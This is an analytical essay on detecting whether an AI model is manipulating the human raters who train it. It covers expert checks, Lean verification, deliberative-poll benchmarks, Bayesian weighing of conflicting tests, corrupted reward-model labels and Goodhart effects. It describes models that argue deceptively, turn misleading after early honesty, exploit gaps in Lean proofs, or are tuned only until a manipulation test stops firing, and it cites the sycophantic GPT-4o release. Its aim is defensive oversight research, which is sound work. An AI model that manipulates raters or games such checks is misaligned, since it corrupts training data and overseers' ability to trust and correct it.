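Long studies also lose participants. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) invited 2,545 Italians to four weekly conversations with a model, and 814 completed all four. Those who finished mostly kept their original convictions. An overseer running a similar study with raters would need to know who left and why. If raters who notice the model's errors are more likely to quit, those who stay will seem easier to persuade than the original group was.

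Early tests may also miss a model that is honest at first and misleads people later. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, some students received correct advice in four conversations and saw it confirmed each time. When the model then argued for a wrong answer in the fifth, it persuaded 96 percent of them, compared with 61 percent of all the students it had advised wrongly in the first four. The 96 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 students. A test of these students' first four conversations would have found only correct advice. To catch such a change, an overseer would have to keep adding new test items for as long as raters worked with the model.

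## When does independent expert judgment settle the question?

Subject experts can help show why raters agree more, provided that the model hasn't influenced the experts too. The overseer asks them to judge a sample of the same outputs and compares their verdicts with the raters'. If raters converge towards the experts' verdicts, better judgment is the more likely cause. If they move away from those verdicts as they agree more, either something has misled them or they have started to apply a different standard.

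Raters' standards may change for innocent reasons, such as new guidelines that require them to reject any answer without sources. If the experts are given the same guidelines and the raters still disagree with the experts, the guidelines alone can't explain the disagreement.

The overall match between raters and experts can be misleading, because a model can raise it by making all its answers sound more convincing. Suppose experts approve 80 percent of a model's answers, and raters become more willing to approve both good and bad ones. The overall match can rise even though raters now approve more bad answers, because there are more good answers than bad.

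| Experts' verdict | Share of answers | Raters match experts at first | Raters match experts later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| Reject | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| All answers | 100% | 74% | 80% |

Raters now match the experts more often overall, although they approve most of the bad answers. An overseer therefore needs separate agreement rates for the answers experts approve and the answers they reject, with enough rejected answers in the sample.

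### What independence requires

Experts must give their verdicts before they see the model's argument. The experience of Choi and colleagues' policy specialists suggests that expertise alone may not protect them from its influence. A consensus that includes people who have seen the argument, like the one in the video-labelling pilot, isn't independent. If the output is an essay, experts can't judge it without reading the argument, but they can write down their own answer to the question first.

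The experts must also work without consulting the model or any similar model. Many experts consult AI in other settings. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, in which over half of the reviewers had used AI tools while reviewing papers, sometimes against the rules. Using a different company's model would not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same scientific paper, two criticisms from different AI models made the same point 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two from different human reviewers.

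Experts also need enough time, or they will use the same shortcuts as hurried raters. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study had at least a month for each paper and spent about three hours on it, while Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for a long passage.

Finally, experts should judge separately, so that one confident person doesn't decide for everyone. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which several experts judge the same responses without seeing one another's verdicts. *Thomson* (2026) also recommends starting with independent judgments, then discussing only the cases that need it.

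Because experts are expensive, developers often train or instruct an AI judge to imitate them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* accepts such a judge once its F1 score against the experts passes 0.70. If precision and recall were both 0.70, the judge would miss three in ten of the faults the experts found, and three in ten of the faults it reported would not be among theirs. That may be good enough for routine screening, but it is a weak check on manipulation, especially if the judge is related to the suspected model and makes the same mistakes.

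### Where a computer can replace the expert

A computer can check some outputs, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive they are. The clearest case is Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this lets researchers trust AI-generated mathematics. An overseer could compare raters' verdicts on a set of proofs with the computer's to see whether the raters had become better at rejecting faulty ones.

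Formal proofs tend to be long. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version, and he suspects it is very large in theoretical computer science. The length matters little here because nobody has to read the whole proof.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a person must still confirm that this statement means what the title claims. A file can also assume extra axioms, or contain the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. A model optimizing for approval could exploit any of these gaps, but they are much smaller than the gaps in an ordinary argument, and a specialist knows where to look for them.

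Tests of computer programs give weaker assurance, because a program can pass every test and still fail in a situation the tests don't cover. Neither kind of check can show whether an explanation is clear or advice is wise, so an overseer still needs people for much of what raters judge.

### How often experts agree with one another

Experts are a noisy standard. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists worked in the same subfields as the papers. They first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. For 27 of the papers, two scientists did this independently.

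| Judgment | Criticisms that both judged | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Evidence sufficient or not | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the low kappas for correctness and evidence to lopsided labels, since the scientists called most criticisms correct and well supported. They therefore prefer AC1, which is much higher. But the kappa for correctness is also low because the scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were incorrect. Both scientists must have called 743 criticisms correct, because only those went on to the question about significance. They agreed on about 779 in total, so they both called only about 36 incorrect, and they split on the other 129. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about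 36 percent of the time. An overseer needs these verdicts to tell whether raters are approving wrong answers.

The scientists agreed more about which AI-written criticisms were correct (kappa 0.47) than about which human-written ones were (0.12). The AI reviewers had to quote evidence for every claim, which may have made their mistakes easier to spot. If so, asking a model to cite specific evidence would make expert checks more reliable.

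The scientists had no training session before they started. A session might have raised agreement, but it would also have exposed them all to the same influence, so a developer who trains experts together should check that the training doesn't simply pass on the developer's own view of the answers.

Whole committees of experts also disagree. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2014 and 2021, the conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

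### How noise affects the number of items

Disagreement among experts makes a change in raters' accuracy look smaller than it is. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the raters' accuracy falls from 70 to 60 percent. Experts who were always right would reveal the whole fall of 10 points. If each expert is right only 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the raters', a rater and an expert match when both are right or both are wrong. The match therefore falls from

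0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

to

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56,

which is only 6 points. The number of items needed to detect a difference depends on the square of its size, so the overseer needs about (10/6)², or 2.8, times as many items.

Two such experts would agree with each other 68 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.36, and 1/0.36 is also 2.8. The figures match because, when experts are equally reliable and their mistakes are independent of one another's and of the raters', an overseer needs roughly 1/kappa times as many items as with a perfect answer key. If 200 items were enough with a perfect key, the overseer would need about 710 at the kappa of 0.28 that Kim and colleagues found for correctness, and about 650 at the 0.31 they found for significance.

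Averaging three experts' verdicts on each item would reduce the number of items needed from 710 to about 370, but it would require about 1,110 expert judgments instead of 710. If outputs are plentiful and experts' time is scarce, it is more efficient to collect one expert judgment on each of many items and have a second expert judge just enough of them to estimate kappa.

Noise also limits how closely raters can match experts. In the example above, even raters who never made a mistake would match an expert only 80 percent of the time. If they matched 90 percent of the time, the overseer should suspect that the raters and experts were making the same mistakes, perhaps because both had consulted the same model. Adding more items would not correct for these shared mistakes.

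### Questions with no agreed answer

Experts can't supply a correct verdict on contested questions, such as how a country should reform its taxes, but an overseer can still ask whether a model changes people's minds the way fair discussion does. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their opinions again.

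The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics concerned AI chatbots, and the rest included taxes, voting and energy. One proposal was to give every adult $1,000 a month. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each of them a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for an average of 10 minutes. The others, the control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on a 0–10 scale before and after the conversation.

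Proposals that had gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more support after conversations with the models. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals and those about AI, and the researchers found no sign of it in the control group. The shift therefore seems to have come from talking about the topic, not just from using a chatbot.

However, people disagreed more after conversations with models. The standard deviation of their opinions grew by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about AI. After deliberation, it shrank by 0.13. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican also narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, but did not change significantly after the conversations with models.

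The growth in spread is less certain than the association. It did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so part of it may have come from asking people the same questions twice. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, whereas a deliberative poll would have exposed them to people who disagreed, but did not test this explanation. Even if the models had no effect on the spread, only legitimate deliberation brought people's views closer together, so an overseer who treated convergence as a sign of manipulation would have suspected the deliberation rather than the models.

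The six models changed participants' opinions in similar ways, even though participants rated them differently. Participants rated DeepSeek's side of the conversation as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 significantly lower ratings on most such questions. Raters who dislike a model's answers may therefore be no less open to its influence.

A developer could adapt the method by having some raters discuss contested outputs with one another, using balanced materials and no AI, and comparing how their views change with how exposed raters' views change. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a later account for general readers, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt treat a zero or, especially, negative correlation as the warning sign. They don't regard a perfect correlation as ideal, partly because a different sample of citizens might have changed their minds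 differently. The comparison also goes out of date. The supplement to *DeliberationBench* explains that the researchers left out many proposals because the polls were too old to trust, even when the issues were more pressing than those they kept.

### Manipulation into a true belief

Even if raters converge on what independent experts say, and the experts are right, the model may have manipulated the raters, because people can be manipulated into a true belief. Matching the experts shows that the raters are accurate, but not that the influence on them was legitimate.

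In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna deliberately doesn't mention some facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her pro-choice position, because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion. She tells no lies, offers what she considers sound arguments, and may well be right. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it wrongs Bob by denying him evidence he would have wanted to weigh for himself.

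A model could treat raters the same way. Suppose it writes a correct program that displays a harmless warning, which many raters would mistake for a fault. If the model explains the code accurately but hides the warning, raters will approve the program, experts will agree with them, and the raters' accuracy will rise.

On Breakey's account, a speaker who leaves something out for lack of time isn't manipulating anyone, and neither is an advocate whose audience has good reason to expect only one side of the case. A rater who knows that a model has been assigned one side of a debate therefore has less reason to object to omissions than a rater who takes the same text for neutral advice. A tactic fails Breakey's "sunlight test" if it works only while the other person doesn't know about it. An overseer could apply this test by showing raters what the model left out and asking whether they would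 still approve the answer.

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons or sound arguments. Gorin also describes a doctor who helps a severely depressed patient by exploiting the framing effect, the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on their wording. The patient makes a decision that fits her own considered judgment but that depression had made difficult. The wording led her to that decision, where normally her own reasoning would have.

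According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo similarly counts it as manipulation to interfere with people's reasoning so that they do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Gorin's later work describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For raters, this idea can be applied by asking whether the same technique would have worked equally well for a wrong answer. The reversal test comes close to measuring that. Jones and colleagues' students followed GPT-4.5 to right and wrong answers about equally often, so its influence seems to have depended little on whether the answer was right, even for students who ended up right.

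Even when a label is correct, it matters how raters arrived at it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives a moral reason, classing manipulation as a "process harm", which lies in how someone is influenced. It also matters in practice because training reinforces whatever raters approve. If a misleading style helps correct answers get approved, the style will become more common, and it may later help wrong answers get approved too.

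Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their benchmark. A model could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by giving faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leads people to true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

### When the model knows more than the experts

Raters may move away from the experts because the experts are wrong, and this becomes more likely as models improve. In Kim and colleagues' study, which predates the strongest current models, the scientists judged 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2 percent of those by each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82 percent of these to be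 correct.

But a model that is better overall can still be wrong where it disagrees with an expert. GPT-5.2's criticisms were more often significant than the best human reviewer's, but less often correct (86.2 percent versus 92.3 percent). So an overseer has to examine the individual disagreements. Hewitt and colleagues give similar advice for cases where a model and a deliberative poll move people in opposite directions, since the model may have supplied better information than the poll.

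The scientists could recognise many valid points that no human reviewer had raised, but only after reading them. An overseer who doesn't show experts the model's case therefore risks having them miss valid points in it, but once they have seen it, their judgment is no longer independent.

Asking experts for a verdict both before and after they read the model's case avoids some of the problem. Annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their writers, worked in this order, and several times the model had identified something they had overlooked. For example, they had missed that an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" belonged under the label "vegetarian".

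Goldman's argument implies that an expert's change of mind is good evidence when the expert would probably have rejected the model's case if it were wrong. An expert who runs the code and sees it fail as the model predicted meets that condition, but one who merely finds the argument convincing may not.

Eventually there may be no expert who can judge a model's output. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model with assistance, and experts who took no part in producing the output then judge how well the non-experts did. This design works only if the experts can evaluate the output reliably. If a model surpassed every expert, a computer could still check a formal proof. But for medical or policy advice, the overseer could not tell from an expert's disagreement whether the raters had learned something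 new or been misled.

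## What should be concluded when the tests disagree?

When the tests disagree, an overseer should give more weight to results that manipulation would produce and other causes usually wouldn't, and then look for why the tests conflict. Counting how many tests support each cause would be misleading, because some of them barely distinguish between the causes.

The table shows the typical result of each cause acting alone. A dagger marks a prediction that appears in more than one row of the same column. The spread of reasons is measured among raters who gave the same label. The experts use the raters' guidelines but have not seen the model's arguments.

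| Cause | Agreement | Spread of reasons | Held-out accuracy | Match with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better outputs | Rises † | Little change † | No change | Rises † |
| Clearer guidelines | Rises † | Narrows † | Rises † | Rises † |
| Learning | Rises † | Little change † | Rises † | Rises † |
| Honest persuasion by the model | Rises † | Narrows † | Rises † | Rises † |
| Manipulation | Rises † | Narrows † | Falls | Falls |

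Every explanation in the table predicts the same result for agreement. Clearer guidelines and honest persuasion have the same predictions in all four columns, so distinguishing them requires another comparison, such as giving the new guidelines to raters who have never seen the model's arguments.

All of these predictions have exceptions. Manipulation can lower agreement by splitting a majority who were right. A made-up fact about one answer may not affect held-out accuracy. Raters who have learned something the experts don't know will agree with the experts less. A bad rubric can produce every result in the bottom row without any manipulation.

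### A worked case

Imagine a rating programme that introduces new guidelines and a new model in the same month. Afterwards, raters agree more, their reasons are narrower, their accuracy on held-out items has fallen, and their verdicts are further from the experts'. The overseer starts with a 5 percent probability of manipulation and, to keep the arithmetic simple, assumes that manipulation would produce each of these results 60 percent of the time. Without manipulation, they would occur 40, 30, 15 and 12 percent of the time. The likelihood ratios are therefore 1.5, 2, 4 and 5, and Bayes' rule gives odds of

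(5/95) × 1.5 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 3.16,

or a probability of about 76 percent.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent of one another once we know whether the model is manipulating anyone. *Sensitivity of inferences in forensic genetics to assumptions about founding genes* (2009) describes the same condition for DNA evidence. Forensic scientists generally choose genetic markers from different chromosomes so that they can multiply the ratios, but multiplying them is wrong if an unobserved factor affects all the markers.

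In the rating programme, agreement and reasons come from the same ratings. If many raters accepted one argument, they would agree more and also give the same reason, so the two results may have a single cause. If only the narrowing of reasons is counted, the product is 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 and the probability is about 68 percent.

Dropping the agreement result entirely may be too cautious. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much evidence several reports from one source provide. Three matching reports counted as 1.7 independent ones when the correlation between their errors was 0.3, and as 1.3 when it was 0.6. They counted as a single report only when the correlation was 1. If rising agreement adds something to the narrower reasons, but less than it would alone, the probability lies between 68 and 76 percent, a range too narrow to affect most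 decisions.

### When the two strongest tests share a fault

Held-out accuracy and agreement with experts provide most of the evidence, so a connection between these two tests matters much more than a connection between other tests. In this programme the guidelines have just changed. If the answer key and the experts both still follow the old guidelines, raters who correctly apply the new ones will seem to get worse on both tests.

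Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of this, with or without manipulation, and that it would always produce both bad results. Suppose also that each test still gives a bad result as often as before. Without manipulation, bad results must then be rare in the other 90 percent of cases, at about 5.6 percent for held-out accuracy and 2.2 percent for the experts. If the tests are independent in those cases, the chance that both look bad is

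0.10 + 0.90 × 0.056 × 0.022 = 0.10.

With manipulation, the same calculation gives

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.556 × 0.556 = 0.38.

The likelihood ratio for the two results together is about 3.7 instead of 20, and the probability of manipulation is 28 percent instead of 68 percent. The two bad results together are slightly weaker evidence of manipulation than either one alone, because an outdated standard is now the main innocent explanation for seeing both.

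Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine different kinds of study. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) recommends comparing approaches whose main biases are unrelated, and stating in advance which way each bias would push the result. Running several statistical methods on one dataset doesn't qualify, because they would all be affected by the same errors in the data. Measuring both agreement and reasons in one set of ratings has the same weakness.

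Agreement between approaches is most convincing when their biases push in opposite directions. Held-out probes tend to miss manipulation that concerns a single answer, while comparison with experts tends to raise false alarms when the model is more accurate than the experts. If both point to manipulation, neither weakness explains the result. But *Triangulation in biomedical research* warns that methods can agree because they share a bias, as they would here if they relied on the same outdated answer key.

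### If the experts side with the raters

The estimate changes if the raters in the original case have not moved away from the experts. This happens 40 percent of the time with manipulation and 88 percent without it, a likelihood ratio of 0.45. Together with the narrower reasons and the fall in held-out accuracy, it gives a probability of manipulation of about 16 percent, down from 68 percent but still three times the starting figure.

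The ratio of 5 for the original result does not determine the ratio for the opposite result. If the chances of moving away from the experts had been 90 percent with manipulation and 18 percent without it, the ratio would also have been 5, but the ratio for staying close to the experts would have been only 0.12, and the probability would have returned to 5 percent. The overseer therefore has to estimate how often manipulation would leave raters close to the experts, for example by persuading them of something true.

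Inconsistent results can also help decide what further research is needed, as Lawlor and colleagues advise. Here, the experts may have used the new guidelines while the answer key still reflects the old ones. If the developer corrects the key and finds that accuracy on held-out items didn't fall after all, the probability of manipulation drops to about 2 percent. If the key was right, the developer should next suspect that the experts have been influenced too, or that raters have improved at most of their work but become worse at part of it.

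All these percentages depend on invented rates. If each of the three ratios that multiply to 40 were half as large, the result would be 21 percent instead of 68. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumption matters most. An overseer without records to estimate the rates from should report a range.

### A model that is mostly right and also misleads

More than one row of the table can apply to the same model. A model can give raters good explanations of most answers and mislead them about a few, and the benefit from the good explanations can hide the harm.

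In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's honest arguments raised people's accuracy from 70.2 to 82.4 percent, and its deceptive ones lowered it to 55.1 percent. If a model with the same effects argued for the wrong answer on one question in ten, average accuracy would be 79.7 percent. An overseer would see an improvement of more than 9 points, even though people did 15 points worse on the questions where the model misled them than they would have without it. The average would fall below 70.2 percent only if the model argued for the wrong answer on more than about 45 percent of questions.

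Such a model would also arouse less distrust than Claude did. People in the quiz followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right one, compared with 72.6 percent of the time otherwise.

Mixed effects also weaken the held-out test in the worked case. Suppose half of all manipulative models are also so helpful that accuracy falls with them only 15 percent of the time, the same rate as with honest models. Accuracy would then fall in 37.5 percent of manipulation cases instead of 60 percent. The likelihood ratio for a fall would be 2.5, and the overall probability of manipulation would be 57 percent instead of 68. A rise in accuracy would also be weaker evidence against manipulation.

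If separate results for each kind of item show that raters have become better at checking arithmetic but worse at checking citations, the developer can keep the arithmetic ratings and set aside the citation ratings.

### Comparing the two errors

The developer can't decide what to do from the probability of manipulation alone, because a false alarm and a miss have different consequences. A developer who acts on a false alarm discards real improvement. If raters' accuracy has risen from 70 to 80 percent and the developer replaces 10,000 new ratings with 10,000 old ones, the training data will contain about 1,000 more wrong labels. The developer may also withdraw guidelines that were working. Removing only some raters' labels can change the results too, since the filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tested reversed almost a fifth of majority verdicts.

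If manipulation goes undetected, the next model can be trained on the judgments of raters the current model has misled. The next model may then mislead raters in the same way, and their judgments may be used to train its successor.

Doctors weigh similar errors when they decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that treating everyone with at least a 5 percent risk of a disease implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. In general, a response is worthwhile when the probability of manipulation exceeds

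cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + harm the response would prevent).

How probable manipulation must be to justify a response depends on the response. Suppose training on manipulated ratings would do 50 units of harm, needlessly delaying the use of sound ratings would do 5, and permanently discarding sound ratings would do 50. Delay is then worthwhile when the probability of manipulation is above 9 percent, and discarding the ratings is worthwhile when it is above 50 percent. In the worked case, a probability of 68 or 76 percent would justify discarding the ratings, 16 or 28 percent would justify only a delay, and 2 percent would justify neither.

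Tests disagreed before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Expert testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, and now says it will block releases over such concerns even when other measures look good. The minority of tests was right in this case, but companies have less reason to publish cases in which testers' unease proved unfounded, so we can't tell how often such unease is justified.

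### How bad labels can escape notice

The usual check on a reward model may not reveal that its training labels have become worse. In a March 2026 experiment, Wu randomly swapped some of the labels on 160,800 pairs of AI responses, so that the rejected response counted as the preferred one, and trained reward models on these pairs. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with unswapped labels.

For the smaller of two models, swapping 10 percent of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, swapping 20 percent by 2.5, and swapping 30 percent by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when Wu had swapped about 16 percent of the labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one.

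Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is fair when 10 percent of the labels are swapped but too strong at 30 percent, where accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Swapping half the labels reduced the model to guessing and lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, so a 4.5-point fall is about a quarter of the model's advantage over chance.

The smaller gap is also less serious than it sounds. If 80 percent of raters prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of 1.39 points. Randomly swapping a fifth of the labels lowers A's share to 68 percent and its lead to 0.75. Random errors can therefore shrink the gaps without changing which response the reward model scores higher, and this probably explains much of the difference between Wu's two measures.

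In practice, however, swapping labels made the reward models less useful for choosing responses. Wu had reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were swapped, and disappeared at 50 percent. The corrupted reward models' own scores kept rising as they had more responses to choose from. This is unavoidable when a model picks the response it scores highest, so a developer can't detect the problem from those scores.

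Which labels were swapped mattered as much as how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40 percent of test pairs. It reversed 20 percent when Wu swapped the same share at random, and 23 percent when Wu swapped the clearest pairs. This particularly matters for persuasion, because people are easier to persuade when they are unsure, as Jones and colleagues found with students.

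Persuaded raters could do more damage than Wu's random swaps. Random errors favour no particular kind of response, while a persuasive model may push many raters towards the same misleading feature, which the reward model can then learn to prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a bias shared by many raters can survive both averaging and quality checks based on agreement. They are writing about stress and have not tested the idea, but the reasoning applies to persuasion too. Wu also left the test labels uncorrupted, whereas a developer often takes training and test labels from the same raters. If a model has misled those raters, the reward model's measured accuracy might not fall.

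However, Wu's results may not apply to commercial reward models, which are often far larger than Wu's models of at most 2 billion parameters and may tolerate more errors. Wu also didn't use the corrupted reward models to train a language model, and a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts the result of that training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with top scores often failed to improve a language model built from a different starting point than their own.

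The damage is easier to detect with a clean reference. Wu could detect it even when only 10 percent of labels were swapped, by training several reward models and comparing them with ones trained on the original labels. Most developers have no such reference, but ratings from unexposed people could provide one.

### Responding in proportion

The cheapest useful response to a warning is often to have unexposed people rate a sample of the same outputs under the new guidelines. If they disagree with the original raters on 45 of 300 outputs, experts can concentrate on those 45 and check a few on which the groups agree, in case both made the same mistake.

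School testing already has a way to check whether raters' standards have changed. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, has current scorers mark answers that others scored in an earlier national assessment, then compares the two sets of scores. A developer could similarly mix old outputs into raters' work and compare the new ratings with the original ones. If the ratings differ, the outputs can't be the reason, because they are the same.

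Developers can also avoid changing guidelines and models at the same time. In 1986, the same national assessment recorded a large, unexplained drop in children's reading scores. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported that the most likely cause was a new test design, which had put old questions in a different context. The official analysis concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." When officials updated their procedures in 2004, they ran the old and new versions side by side to preserve the long-term trend, according to NAGB, the assessment's governing board.

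A developer who introduces one change at a time can miss an effect that two changes have only in combination. OpenAI believes this may have happened with GPT-4o, since each change had looked beneficial individually. A developer can test for it by randomly assigning raters to four groups, one for each combination of old or new guidelines and old or new model. Suppose agreement is 60 percent with both old, 68 percent with only the guidelines new, 66 percent with only the model new, and 80 percent with both new. The guidelines alone account for 8 points of the rise and the model alone for 6. The remaining 6 points appear only when both are new, perhaps because the new model's explanations cite a phrase in the new guidelines.

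If the warning persists, the developer can keep the affected ratings out of training while unexposed raters and experts check them. Storing the ratings instead of deleting them makes a false alarm much less harmful, because the developer can return them to training later. It also preserves the evidence if the alarm was justified.

### When a monitored measure becomes a target

Any measure that an overseer monitors may become less informative once people have a reason to improve it or a training process optimizes for it. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which training a model too hard to raise its score from an imperfect reward model made its true performance worse.

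If a developer keeps adjusting a model until a warning of manipulation disappears, the model may have stopped misleading raters, or it may only have stopped triggering that test. People can also weaken a test. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on raters giving varied reasons might encourage them to word the same reason differently.

A likelihood ratio estimated before a test became a target may no longer hold. If manipulative models come to pass the test as often as honest ones, the ratio for a pass is 1 and the overseer learns nothing from it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping test results out of training, having people who don't train the model run the tests, and reserving some tests that nobody uses to choose between versions of the model.
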